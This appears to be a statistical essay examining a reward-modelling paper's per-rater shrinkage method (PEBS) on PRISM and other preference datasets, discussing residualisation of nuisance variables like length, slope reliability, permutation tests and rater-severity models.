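Hull and Kolesár suggest testing whether the estimates, and their spread, change with the standard error. In their data on middle schools, the least precisely measured schools tended to have the worst effects. Allowing for this reduced the estimated standard deviation of true effects from 0.143 to between 0.090 and 0.095. They recommend shrinking each estimate toward the average for units with similar precision, and Chen's method uses the same idea.

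### Results on PRISM

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM participants, who each gave between 6 and 144 ratings. Raj divided each person's ratings into five parts, estimated the lines from four and predicted the scores in the fifth, repeating this until every part had been predicted. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of a miss in points on the 100-point scale, with extra weight given to large misses.

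| Prediction method | RMSE | Change from one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's scores without a fitted line | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line shared by all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

PEBS reduced the error by 2.19 points, or 8.58%, compared with the shared line (95% confidence interval 7.59% to 9.42%). Giving each rater a separate line accounts for 1.79 points of the improvement, and shrinking those lines accounts for the other 0.40. PEBS predicted better than separate unshrunk lines for 77.3% of raters. However, 392 raters (28.1%) had a larger error with PEBS than with the shared line. Some of these raters will be poorly suited to shrinkage, and others will have had a larger error by chance.

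The gain depends on how the ratings are split between fitting and test data. PRISM participants scored several responses in each conversation, so a random split can put scores from the same conversation in both sets, and the method can learn that conversation's general score level before being tested on it. Kirk and colleagues report that scores vary less after the opening turn, when both responses come from the same model, so knowing this level could improve predictions considerably. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%. Fitting on each person's earlier ratings and testing on the last 20% gave a gain of 7.55%, but that split can also put ratings from one conversation in both sets.

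The 5.88% figure is the better estimate of what PEBS would achieve in a new conversation. On the same test, Raj reports a gain of 8.13% for *P-GenRM* (Zhang et al., 2026), which groups users around learned prototypes. P-GenRM requires extra computation for each prediction, while PEBS needs only two stored numbers for each rater. The larger gain suggests that a single line for each rater leaves out some predictable variation between people.

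### Most of the gain comes from offsets

Raj also tested offsets and slopes separately. Shrunk offsets with a shared slope reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrunk slopes with a shared offset reduced it by only 0.74%. Raj reports that adding slopes to offsets contributes another 1.04 percentage points, although the difference between 8.58% and 7.46% is 1.12. On either figure, most of the gain comes from learning whether a person generally gives high or low scores.

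The gain from offsets doesn't require a working reward model. It persisted when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they no longer matched the responses, because the average score a person gives still helps predict their next one. The gain from slopes disappeared without real reward scores, which is evidence that this gain reflects how raters respond to the content.

The variance estimates help to explain the imbalance. The expected reduction in squared error from personalising the offset is the true offset variance times its shrinkage weight. For the slope, the product is also multiplied by the variance of the reward scores. For a rater like Dana with eight ratings, the expected reduction is 0.625 × 120 = 75 from the offset and only 0.25 × 24 = 6 from the slope. With 72 ratings, the reductions are about 113 and 18, so more data makes slopes more useful, but offsets still matter far more.

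In the test on whole conversations, the gain from offsets alone fell from 7.46% to 4.70%, while the gain added by slopes barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.18 points. The contribution of slopes is small, but it carries over to new conversations. The part of the gain that depended on having seen the same conversation came almost entirely from offsets.

An offset, like leniency, doesn't change how a rater ranks responses, and neither does a steeper positive slope. PEBS's headline improvement of 8.58% is in predicting individual scores, and most of it would remain even if all raters ranked every set of responses the same way.

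### How many ratings does each person need?

When a person has given no ratings, PEBS uses the population line. Raj varied the number of ratings available and found that PEBS began to outperform the shared line at about five ratings per person. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 to match the shared line.

With around three ratings per person, PEBS was worse than the shared line. Raj attributes this to the trade-off between the bias shrinkage adds and the noise it removes, and recommends using the shared line until a person has given five ratings. But if the variances were correct, the shrunk estimate would be at least as good as the population average at any number of ratings. This suggests that PEBS gives very small samples too much weight, perhaps because it misestimates their sampling variance.

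Estimating the true slope variance from the data seems to add little error when there are many raters. In Raj's simulations of 1,394 PRISM-like raters, slopes shrunk with an estimated variance had an expected squared error about 0.2% higher than slopes shrunk with the true variance. The simulated data satisfy the model's assumptions, so the simulations don't test cases where errors cluster within conversations or precision is related to a rater's true slope.

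### Does the method work on other data?

The closest replication used PluriHarms, where PEBS reduced the error in predicting harm scores by 9.66%. Unlike in PRISM, Li and colleagues had every rater judge the same prompts, so a high offset can't result from having received different items. Each person also gave 150 ratings, so shrinkage should make a much smaller correction. With Dana's variances, a slope based on 150 ratings would have a weight of 0.86.

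The ablation on PluriHarms is harder to explain. Using only offsets or only slopes made predictions worse than the shared line, while using both improved them. Raj concludes that both are necessary. But a rater's average over many identical prompts should estimate their scoring level well, so adjusting for it should improve predictions even without a personal slope.

One possible explanation is that this test did not center the reward scores by subtracting their average. For example, if a rater's line is 20 + 15r and the rewards r are around 3, the rater's average score is about 65. If we keep the offset of 20 but replace the slope with a shared value of 10, the prediction is about 50, which is 15 points too low. The offset and slope of a line fitted this way depend on each other, so replacing only one of them with a shared value would increase the error whether or not raters differ in any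 interesting way.

Some of the paper's other tests provide less evidence about people. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria, such as correctness and verbosity, as raters. For coherence, another of the criteria, the change in error ranged from a 42% reduction with one base model to a 171% increase with another. In OASST2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, treating each author as a rater gave a gain of only 1.21%.

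PEBS had almost no effect on MultiPref. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes this dataset as 10,461 pairs of responses with four judgments each, drawn from a pool of 227 annotators. The annotators indicated a clear or slight preference for one response or called the pair a tie, and about 26% of the judgments were ties. These answers are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. A regression on numbered categories treats the step from "tie" to "slightly better" as equal to the step from "slightly better" to "clearly better", although the two may differ.

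Raj developed a formula that uses the variance components to forecast the gain from PEBS, so a developer could decide from a small pilot study whether PEBS is worth running. On four datasets of numerical scores, the forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of the observed gain. On MultiPref, it predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the observed gain was 0.47%.

Raj attributes the failure to the ordinal scale and suggests models with different distributions for the random effects. Another likely reason is that MultiPref records comparisons, in which general leniency cancels out, and leniency was the main source of the gain on PRISM. The size of the forecast is also a reason for caution about variance components in general. The model attributed enough variation to stable differences between raters to predict an 18% improvement, but its estimates of those differences were almost useless for predicting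 the raters' other answers, which a developer would not have learned from the pilot alone.

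## What must be removed before a slope is read as a value difference?

A rater's slope on a feature may be steep because the rater values the feature, or because the feature tends to come with something else the rater likes. For example, if people generally rate longer answers higher, a reward model trained on their ratings will give longer answers higher scores, and a rater who cares only about length will appear to value the general quality those scores are meant to measure. Residualisation removes the part of both the judgment and the feature that nuisance variables such as length explain, and estimates the slope from what is left.

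### The procedure

1. Choose the feature of interest, such as how cautious a response is, and list the nuisance variables. Common ones are length, formatting, position on the screen, topic, the model that wrote the response and the order in the session.
2. Centre within rater, by subtracting each rater's averages from that rater's scores and feature values. This removes leniency. If the rater scored several responses to one prompt, centring within the prompt also removes how much the rater liked the exchange as a whole.
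3. Where raters share items, subtract each item's mean score. The slopes then show how far each rater departs from the average slope.
4. Regress the scores on the nuisance variables, regress the feature on them too, and keep both sets of residuals.
5. For each rater, regress the score residuals on the feature residuals.
6. Estimate the true slope variance by subtracting the sampling variance, and see how far it has fallen compared with the same estimate without step 4.

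Step 4 relies on the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces back to Yule in 1907. Suppose a least-squares regression predicts a score y from a feature x and several nuisance variables. The theorem shows that the coefficient on x equals

$$\hat\beta_x = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde y, \tilde x)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde x)},$$

where the tildes mark residuals after regression on the nuisance variables.

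For example, let a score equal 4 × length + 1 × caution. Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A response with one more unit of caution is on average 0.8 units longer, so a regression on caution alone gives a slope of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2.

Length predicts caution with a slope of 0.8, so the caution residual is caution − 0.8 × length, which has a variance of 0.36. Length predicts the score with a slope of 4.8, so the score residual is also caution − 0.8 × length. The two residuals are identical, so the slope between them is 1, the correct value.

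| What the analyst residualises | Slope on caution |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 |
| The score only | 0.36 |
| Caution only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Residualising only the score fails because the raw caution variable still has a variance of 1, of which only 0.36 is unrelated to length. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that only the feature has to be residualised. *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables* (Chen, Hribar and Melessa, 2018) showed that residualising only the outcome, a common mistake in accounting research, biases both coefficients and standard errors. *On the Use of Residuals as Dependent Variables* (2022) warns that it can produce false positives as well as hide real effects.

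Even in the correct version, rescaling the caution residual to a variance of 1 would change the slope from 1 to 0.6, so slope variances before and after would no longer be in the same units. Standard errors also need a correction. If an analyst removes six nuisance coefficients from one rater's 20 scores and passes only the residuals to a regression program, the program will divide by 19 when it should divide by 13. The sampling variance will then be about a third too small, so some noise will remain in the estimate of true slope variance.

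Fitting everything in one regression avoids these problems. It also suits pairwise choices better, because the theorem is exact for least squares but not for logistic regression. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) includes the difference in word count in the same logistic model as the feature. It then reports how much the predicted chance of winning changes when the feature switches from negative to positive with length held fixed.

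### When raters differ in the nuisance slopes

Suppose every rater gives caution a weight of 1, but their weights on length have a variance of 4. Their raw slopes on caution will have a variance of 0.8² × 4, or 2.56, although they all value caution equally. Residualisation should reduce that variance to zero.

Removing the effect of length may give the wrong caution slope if the analyst uses the same nuisance coefficients for every rater. Suppose a rater's weight on length is 8 instead of the average 4, and length and caution correlated at 0.5 instead of 0.8 in the responses that rater saw. Subtracting 0.8 × length from caution then removes too much. Applying the pooled coefficients to both the ratings and caution gives a caution slope of −0.43, so a rater with an ordinary liking for caution appears to dislike it.

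The solution is to residualise within each rater or to let the nuisance slopes vary by rater as well. Both options use up data, as does residualisation itself. Because residualising caution on length leaves only 36% of its variance, the sampling variance of the caution slope is 2.8 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated.

Pruning correlated features is an alternative that makes estimation easier, but the slope of each remaining feature then also reflects the effects of the dropped features it correlates with. In the worked example, dropping length would leave caution with a slope of 4.2. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) pruned this way in *Who and What?*, starting with 327 linguistic features of potentially harmful texts and keeping one from each correlated cluster.

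### How far does the variance fall in PRISM?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, carried out most of these steps on 29,347 opening responses from PRISM. They measured twelve features of each response, including length, lists and headings, and refusal language. They compared responses within the same conversation, which removes the participant's leniency and the prompt's general effect. They also controlled for source model and position on the screen. These two controls alone explained 19.5% of the variance within conversations, and adding the twelve features raised this to 25.6%.

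Length had the largest average effect, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation. Kirk and colleagues had instructed the models to write no more than 50 words so that length would not confound preferences, but responses still varied enough in length to affect ratings.

Chen and colleagues then estimated how much each feature's slope varied between participants. To adjust for people who stretch or compress the scale, they divided each person's ratings by the typical spread of that person's ratings within a conversation. In raw rating points, the slope for relevance to the prompt had a standard deviation of 1.90 between participants. On the adjusted scale, the standard deviation was 0.002 between participants, compared with 0.156 between conversations. The apparent differences in how much people value relevance seem to have come from how they used the slider.

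The slopes for length, by contrast, had a standard deviation of 0.171 between participants on the adjusted scale, around an average of 0.23. Participants rewarded length more when their prompts were long, so someone who habitually writes long prompts could appear to have a personal taste for long answers. Allowing the effect of length to depend on prompt length and conversation type reduced the standard deviation only to 0.165, a fall of about 7% in the variance.

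The slope for length also varied between conversations held by the same person, again with a standard deviation of 0.171. Chen and colleagues included this variation as a separate component. The average over a person's six or so conversations retains about a sixth of the conversation-level variance, which could otherwise be mistaken for a stable difference between people.

Only one feature's slope varies at a time, while the other features' slopes are fixed. Because of the leakage described above, some of the smaller participant-level differences, such as those for lists and headings (0.076), could partly reflect differences in how much people like longer responses.

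### Removing something the rater values

Removing the effect of length can also remove much of a real preference. A rater who wants thorough answers will prefer longer ones, because thoroughness takes words.

PRISM contains evidence that this happens. Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. Participants whose written feedback in other conversations more often asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in request frequency. The relationship remained, at 0.68 points, when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Their rules for detecting requests missed most of them, so the true strength of the relationship is uncertain, but a person who asks for shorter answers and then rewards them is probably expressing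 a preference.

Researchers must decide whether length is part of the value they are studying or a confound, because a regression cannot settle this. Someone studying whether raters disagree about caution has good reason to remove length, while someone studying whether they disagree about thoroughness does not. Reporting the slope variance with and without a control for length shows how much it depends on that choice. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up experiment on personalised models, reports preferences both ways. The control matters in that experiment because fine-tuning made responses about 297 characters longer, from a baseline of about 879.

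Centring within rater can also remove real differences between groups of raters. Maurer and colleagues gave each rater a separate intercept and found no clear overall effect of characteristics such as age in two datasets. Earlier work on one of these datasets, without rater intercepts, had found such effects. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the intercepts may explain the discrepancy, since an intercept can absorb whatever makes older raters stricter overall. But it can't absorb a difference in slopes, and in that dataset hateful words still affected older raters' judgments more than younger raters'.

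### When raters choose their own topics

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues found that participants' demographics partly predicted their topics. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men. These choices affect which models appear good. Zephyr-7b ranked highly in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite. A participant who asked mostly controversial questions could therefore seem to prefer zephyr's style.

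Centring within a conversation removes the topic's effect on the overall level of scores, but topics can also change slopes. According to Chen and colleagues, the effect of an extra standard deviation of length was 1.68 points higher in conversations on controversial subjects than in unguided ones, and refusal language lowered scores by 1.18 points less. If everyone responded this way, two people with identical tastes would have different slopes because they discussed different things. To remove this difference, the regression needs terms that let the feature's effect depend on the topic.

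Such terms work only if each rater covers several topics, or if different kinds of rater discuss the same ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) study this problem in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. Each user in their study has one objective, either helpfulness or harmlessness, which influences both the prompts they write and the responses they prefer. The parameter ρ is the probability that a prompt's type matches the user's objective. At ρ = 0.5 the prompt type is random, so there is no confounding. At ρ = 1 every user writes only the matching type, so no analysis of the data can separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the person.

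PRISM lies between these extremes. The quota of two conversations per type roughly balances the types within each person, but participants chose their topics freely within each type. The small fall from 0.171 to 0.165 therefore shows that conversation type and prompt length explain little of the variation in length slopes, but topic could still explain more. Kirk and colleagues sorted the prompts into 22 topics, but 30% of the prompts fitted none of them. They also report that people who asked the same question still had different preferences, so topic is unlikely to explain all the variation.

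Controlling for topic can also remove real value differences. A person may ask about religion because faith matters to them, and may want a different kind of answer for the same reason.

### Noise in the feature

Random error in a feature flattens the slope, an effect called attenuation. The estimated slope is, on average, the true slope multiplied by

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance of the true feature}}{\text{variance of the true feature} + \text{variance of the error}}.$$

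If half the variance in a reward score is error, every estimated slope halves and the slope variance falls to a quarter of its true value. This attenuation can also create apparent differences between raters. Suppose two raters both have a true slope of 10 and the error variance is 1. If the true reward has a variance of 3 among the responses one rater saw and 1 among those the other saw, their estimated slopes will average 7.5 and 5.

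Residualisation makes attenuation worse, because it removes part of the true feature but leaves the error. In the worked example, adding an error variance of 0.2 to caution gives a λ of 0.83 before length is removed and 0.64 afterwards. Error in a nuisance variable, such as a topic label, has the opposite effect, because the regression then removes too little. Word counts are exact, but if length were measured with an error variance of 0.25, the residualised slope on caution would be 2.3 instead of 1.

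A text feature can completely fail to measure the intended quality. Chen and colleagues counted phrases that express caution, and the counts were almost unrelated to how safe participants considered a response. A slope on such a count is poor evidence of how much a person values safety.

Raj's reward model picked the response a participant had scored higher in 64% of pairs from people outside its training data. The model's score clearly contains error, but we can't tell how much from this figure, because noise within participants and disagreement between them also limit accuracy.

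### When the feature contains the rater's own score

Some analysts use an item's average score as the feature, to see how closely each rater follows the consensus. Suppose five raters score every item completely at random. Because each rater's score makes up a fifth of the average, regressing that score on the average gives an expected slope of 1, as if all five shared the same taste. Regressing it on the average of the other four raters' scores gives the correct expected slope of 0.

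Subtracting item means, as in step 3, shrinks the slope variance, which is a milder problem. When two raters differ by 10 points, for example, each deviates from their mean by only 5. If the same m raters score every item, the slope variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/m, which halves it for two raters but reduces it by only 1% for the 100 raters in PluriHarms. Multiplying the estimated variance by m/(m − 1) corrects this.

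The reward scores in PEBS can also reintroduce raters' own scores, though less visibly, because Raj trained the reward model on ratings from about 80% of the participants. If this made those participants' slopes 5 points steeper than everyone else's, it would account for 4 of the estimated slope variance of 26.2. It would be safer to train a reward model on each half of the participants and use it to score the other half's responses. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution when they measured how people perceived each source model, using ratings from one half of the participants to analyse the other half.

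### The missing step in PEBS

Raj claims that the slope variance in PRISM mostly reflects values. This claim depends on a residualisation procedure, but the paper refers readers to the project's public repository for the details. The paper doesn't list the nuisance variables, state whether the procedure removed them from both the ratings and the reward scores, or report how far the slope variance fell, so readers can't check this step from the paper alone.

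How Raj handled length matters most, because participants' stable differences were largest for length in the analysis by Chen and colleagues. If Raj removed length, that probably removed some real preferences too. If Raj didn't remove it, part of what the paper calls value differences may be a preference for longer or shorter answers.

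## How reliable is one rater's slope?

Removing nuisance variables makes a slope easier to interpret but not more precise. A rater who has judged only a few responses may have a steep slope by luck, and a few more ratings could flatten it. Slope reliability is the share of variance in estimated slopes that is true difference between raters and not estimation error. For rater j, it is

$$R_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}, \qquad V_j = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_j \operatorname{Var}_j(r)}.$$

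This is the shrinkage weight in PEBS. As before, τ² is the variance of true slopes across raters, $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's slope, σ² is the residual variance, $n_j$ is the number of ratings, and $\operatorname{Var}_j(r)$ is the variance of reward scores among the responses the rater judged.

Psychologists use the same ratio in diary studies. Participants might report every day whether something stressful happened and how bad they feel, and each person's slope is how much worse they feel on stressful days. Neubauer and Schmiedek (2020) call the reliability of such slopes "within-person coupling reliability" in *Studying within-person variation and within-person couplings in intensive longitudinal data*. This reliability depends on the same four quantities as the formula for raters. When psychologists collected daily diaries over repeated periods, both the reliability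 of the slopes and their correlation between periods were rather low, although researchers had often treated this reaction to stress as a stable trait.

### Slope reliability in PRISM

Raj reports a slope variance of 26.2 for PRISM and a residual standard deviation of 23.5 points, which is a variance of about 552. If the reward scores have a variance of 1 within each rater, these figures imply the following:

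| Ratings from the rater | Sampling variance | Slope reliability | True variance ÷ sampling variance | Chance of ordering two such raters correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the fewest) | 92.0 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 66% |
| 20 | 27.6 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 75% |
| 46 (about the average) | 12.0 | 0.69 | 2.2 | 81% |
| 144 (the most) | 3.8 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 88% |

The last column shows how often the rater with the steeper estimated slope also has the steeper true slope, assuming true slopes and errors are normally distributed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 20 ratings from each rater, an analyst would get the order wrong for one pair in four.

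The paper's other figure for the slope variance, 23.2, would lower the four reliabilities to 0.20, 0.46, 0.66 and 0.86. The assumed reward variance of 1 matters more, but Raj seems to have used a similar value. The largest ratio of sampling variance to true slope variance in the paper is about 4, and a slope variance of 23.2 with a reward variance of 1 gives 3.97 for a rater with six ratings.

Reliability also determines how closely estimated slopes follow true ones. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* derives this correlation for people's rates of change over time. The covariance between estimated and true slopes is τ², because the estimation error is unrelated to the true slope. The correlation is therefore

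$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{(\tau^2+V_j)\,\tau^2}} = \sqrt{R_j}.$$

Noise in the estimated slopes limits what an analyst can learn by comparing them with raters' other characteristics. If raters' true slopes correlated with age at 0.3, slopes estimated from six ratings each would correlate with age at only 0.14. With 144 ratings each, the correlation would be 0.28. A weak correlation may therefore mean that age hardly matters or that the slopes are too noisy to show its effect.

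Recruiting more raters gives a better estimate of τ² but does not make any one rater's slope more reliable. A more reliable slope requires more ratings from the same person or responses that differ more on the feature. With twenty ratings, the slope's reliability would be 0.79 if the responses had a reward variance of 4, compared with 0.49 if the variance were 1. In *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies*, Basagaña and Spiegelman (2022) analyse how to divide a fixed budget between more participants and more measurements of each one. They aim to compare groups, and a study of individuals would need to spend more of the budget on repeated measurements.

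Residualisation usually lowers reliability. If removing length left 36% of the reward variance, as it did for caution in the earlier worked example, and the slope and residual variances stayed the same, the reliability of a slope estimated from 20 ratings would fall from 0.49 to 0.25.

### Comparing two halves of a rater's data

The formula depends on assumptions about the errors, so an analyst should also check whether slopes repeat in the data. The simplest check is to split each rater's ratings in half, estimate a slope from each half, and correlate the two sets of slopes across raters.

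This correlation is too low as an estimate of the full slope's reliability, because each half contains only half the ratings. If c is the correlation between halves, the Spearman–Brown correction gives the reliability of the full set as

$$R = \frac{2c}{1+c}.$$

For PRISM raters with 46 ratings each, the published variances predict a correlation of 0.52 between slopes estimated from two halves of 23 ratings. The correction raises this to 0.69, matching the table. A much lower result from the actual ratings would suggest that the formula understates the sampling variance.

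Researchers often split the data into odd and even days, as in *Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability*, a study of people's moods. PRISM would be better split into odd and even conversations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the effect of length on ratings varied as much between one person's conversations as between people. If ratings from the same conversation appear in both halves, anything peculiar to that conversation will make the halves agree and look like a lasting trait of the rater.

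Their estimates also imply a limit on how reliable a person's length slope can be. With equal variances between people and between conversations, the average slope over six conversations can have a reliability of at most 1/(1 + 1/6), or 0.86. More conversations would raise this limit, but more ratings within the same six would not.

A small share of raters with very little data can noticeably lower the overall reliability. Suppose 90% of raters have 46 ratings and the other 10% have six. The mean sampling variance is then about 20, and the overall reliability falls from 0.69 to 0.57. It could fall further in practice, because splitting six ratings in half leaves only three, and three responses with similar reward scores can produce an extreme slope. Reporting reliability separately for raters with different amounts of data is therefore more informative.

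Comparing early with late ratings can detect gradual changes that an odd–even split misses because both of its halves cover the whole period. *Do you feel your body right now?*, a study of bodily sensations in daily life, compares scores from the first and second halves of its prompts. If raters' slopes agree well between odd and even conversations but poorly between early and late ones, their tastes or their use of the scale probably changed. High agreement in both comparisons would show stability only over the period of data collection. The study of moods also compared measurements taken a year apart, which is a stronger test of whether a difference lasts.

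Raj's test on each person's last 20% of ratings doesn't establish whether slopes are stable. Most of the gain from PEBS comes from offsets, so the result could be similar even if slopes changed considerably.

### Do raters' slopes differ at all?

An analyst can also test whether the slope variance exceeds zero. If all raters had the same true slope, subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the estimated slopes would still give a positive result about half the time by chance. Walters, in *Empirical Bayes Methods*, interprets a positive result as more spread than noise would produce, but the analyst also needs to know how large a result chance could produce.

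One way to check is to shuffle the rater labels. The analyst subtracts each rater's average score, randomly reassigns the ratings to raters while keeping the number per rater the same, and estimates the slope variance again. Repeating this many times shows what estimates to expect when the labels carry no information about the raters. If none of 999 shuffles gives an estimate as large as the original, the p-value is 0.001. If the shuffled estimates are well above zero on average, the method is subtracting too little noise.

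Shuffling the rater labels removes only the differences between raters and preserves the average relationship between rewards and ratings. Raj shuffled the reward scores instead, which destroys that relationship for every rater.

Shuffling individual ratings also breaks up the conversations. The analyst can keep them intact by centring the scores within each conversation and reassigning whole conversations. Suppose every rater has six equally informative conversations, and the slope variance estimate is 26 for the real data and averages 8 across the shuffles. Each shuffled rater combines six conversations, usually from six different people, so one sixth of the true variance between people remains after shuffling. The true variance is therefore (26 − 8) × 6/5, or 21.6. The remaining 4.4 comes from differences between conversations.

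A faster alternative is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit of a model with varying slopes to one with a single shared slope. Because a variance cannot be negative, the usual p-value is too large, so analysts commonly halve it when the models differ only in the slope variance.

A significant test for differences between raters doesn't mean that individual slopes are reliable. Meta-analysts use the Q statistic to test whether studies have different true effects, and it can also test whether raters have different true slopes. Each rater's squared distance from the average slope is divided by that rater's sampling variance, and Q is the sum of the results. With 1,394 raters who all had the same true slope, Q would be about 1,393, with a standard deviation of about 53. If each rater had only six ratings and the PRISM variances were correct, Q would be about 1,790, which is 7.5 standard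 deviations higher. The test would leave almost no doubt that raters' true slopes differ, even though each rater's estimated slope would have a reliability of only 0.22.

### The reported signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6

Raj attributes most of the slope variance in PRISM to value differences rather than noise within raters, citing a signal-to-noise ratio for slopes ("slope-SNR") of 15.6, with an interval from 13.8 to 17.5. The paper doesn't define this ratio.

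The natural signal-to-noise ratio for a rater's slope is the true variance in slopes across raters divided by the sampling variance of that rater's estimated slope. This ratio is only 6.8 for a rater with 144 ratings, the most in the dataset, and 2.2 for a rater with the average number. Reaching a ratio of 15.6, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.94, would take about 329 ratings from each rater.

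Different values for the inputs could narrow the gap. If the reward scores had a variance of 2.3 within each rater, the ratio would reach 15.6 at 144 ratings. At 46 ratings, the same ratio would require a variance of about 7. Residualisation could also raise the ratio by explaining some of the residual variance, but for the rater with 144 ratings it would have to reduce that variance from 552 to 242. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, source model, screen position and twelve features of the responses together explained only about a quarter of the variance within conversations.

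It is slightly unclear what the residual variance includes. Raj describes 23.5 as the residual standard deviation around the population line, which suggests that it still includes differences in raters' offsets and slopes. Subtracting those would leave a variance of about 410 and raise the ratio for 144 ratings to 9.2, but a variance that low seems unlikely. PEBS adjusts for each rater's offset and slope, and it still had a typical prediction error of 23.33 points, or 544 when squared. Errors in the fitted lines should account for only about 20 of that 544 for an average rater.

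The ratio might instead be the slope variance divided by its own standard error, which measures how confidently we can say that raters differ at all. If 1,394 raters had between 30 and 46 ratings each, the ratio would be about 15 to 18. The published 15.6 falls in that range, though this may be a coincidence. Such a ratio would be little guide to individual raters, because it doubles when the number of raters quadruples, even if each rater's slope is no more reliable.

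"Noise" could instead mean only changes in a rater's judgment between occasions. The sampling variance in the table also includes the effect of stable tastes that the reward score misses. Suppose a rater loves jokes, the reward score ignores them, and the highest-scoring responses the rater saw happened to contain jokes. The rater's slope would be too steep. It would be just as steep if the rater scored the same responses again, but not if the rater scored a new set. A ratio based only on occasion noise would therefore be higher, but it would measure whether slopes repeat on the same responses, not whether they apply to new ones. PRISM contains too few true repeats to estimate this ratio well.

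A weaker version of Raj's claim is plausible. The 26.2 is what remains after subtracting the sampling variance, so if the subtraction is accurate, it already excludes rating noise. Even before the subtraction, true differences make up about 69% of the variance in estimated slopes for raters with the average amount of data. For raters with fewer than about 21 ratings, estimation error makes up more than half of that variance. The true differences may not be differences in values, since a rater who always stretches the scale also has a reliably steep slope. Raj notes that the comparison with noise covers only PRISM, not PluriHarms or the other datasets.

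### Slopes explain little of the variation in ratings

Differences in slope account for a small share of the variation in PRISM scores, so even if they all reflected values, it wouldn't follow that most disagreement does. With a reward variance of 1, the variation in scores around the shared line consists of a residual variance of 552 (about 80% of the total), an offset variance of 115.7 (17%) and a slope variance of 26.2 (just under 4%). If the 552 already includes offsets and slopes, the shares are about 74%, 21% and 5%.

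The slope adds nothing to the variance for a response at the rater's usual reward level and about 105 for a response two units above or below it. Responses that far from the usual level are uncommon if the reward variance is 1, and even for them the slope's contribution is less than a fifth of the residual variance.

Besides occasion noise, the residual includes stable tastes that the reward score misses and the mood of a particular conversation. If occasion noise had a standard deviation of 15 points, it would account for 225 of the residual variance of 552. The other sources would account for the remaining 327, which would be more than twelve times the slope variance if it were all stable taste. If occasion noise had a standard deviation of 23.5 points, it would account for the entire residual, leaving no stable taste. PRISM's slopes and offsets would look the same in both cases.

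## Are stable differences between raters differences in values?

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives a similar result, and valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Similarly, a rater's slope may recur in every batch of ratings but come from how the rater uses the rating scale, reads the question or reacts to working conditions, rather than from the rater's values. *Beyond Consensus* separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't, but a model can learn a systematic misreading of the question as easily as a value.

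Raj attributes the variance in these slopes mainly to value differences in one passage, but in another calls it "calibration heterogeneity", meaning that raters convert the same quality into different scores, and contrasts this with disagreement about content. After shrinkage, 1,393 of the 1,394 PRISM participants had positive slopes. Shrinkage pulls slopes toward the positive average, but the result suggests that nearly everyone favoured the responses the reward model scored higher, and that participants differed mainly in how steeply their own scores rose with the model's. Either stronger preferences or wider use of the slider would produce steeper slopes.

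### Severity and use of the scale

Educational testers have long had to compare essays marked by strict and lenient examiners. Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the habits of the examiner together. For response n, criterion i, rater j and score k, one version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}.$$

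Here θ is the response's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is the rater's own threshold for moving up from score k − 1 to k. Suppose a response has a quality of 1, and the criterion's difficulty and the threshold between 5 and 6 are both zero. A rater of average severity (ρ = 0) choosing between those two scores has a 73% chance of giving the 6, compared with 38% for a rater with a severity of 1.5.

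The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale. Someone who stays near the middle needs a superb response to give a 7 and a terrible one to give a 1, so their thresholds lie far apart. An analyst can estimate all this only if the sets of responses that raters score overlap enough, so PRISM can't be used for it.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to summaries of 639 news articles that OpenAI collected. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

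The adjustment changed the ranking of the 19 sources of summaries, which included language models and human writers. The model T5 had the highest raw average among the machine-written summaries. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good or bad because of who scored them.

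That explanation is doubtful, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged. A severe rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each system, and could not estimate one model covering all the systems at once. Separate fits don't automatically share a common scale, so the new ranking may partly reflect the method. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

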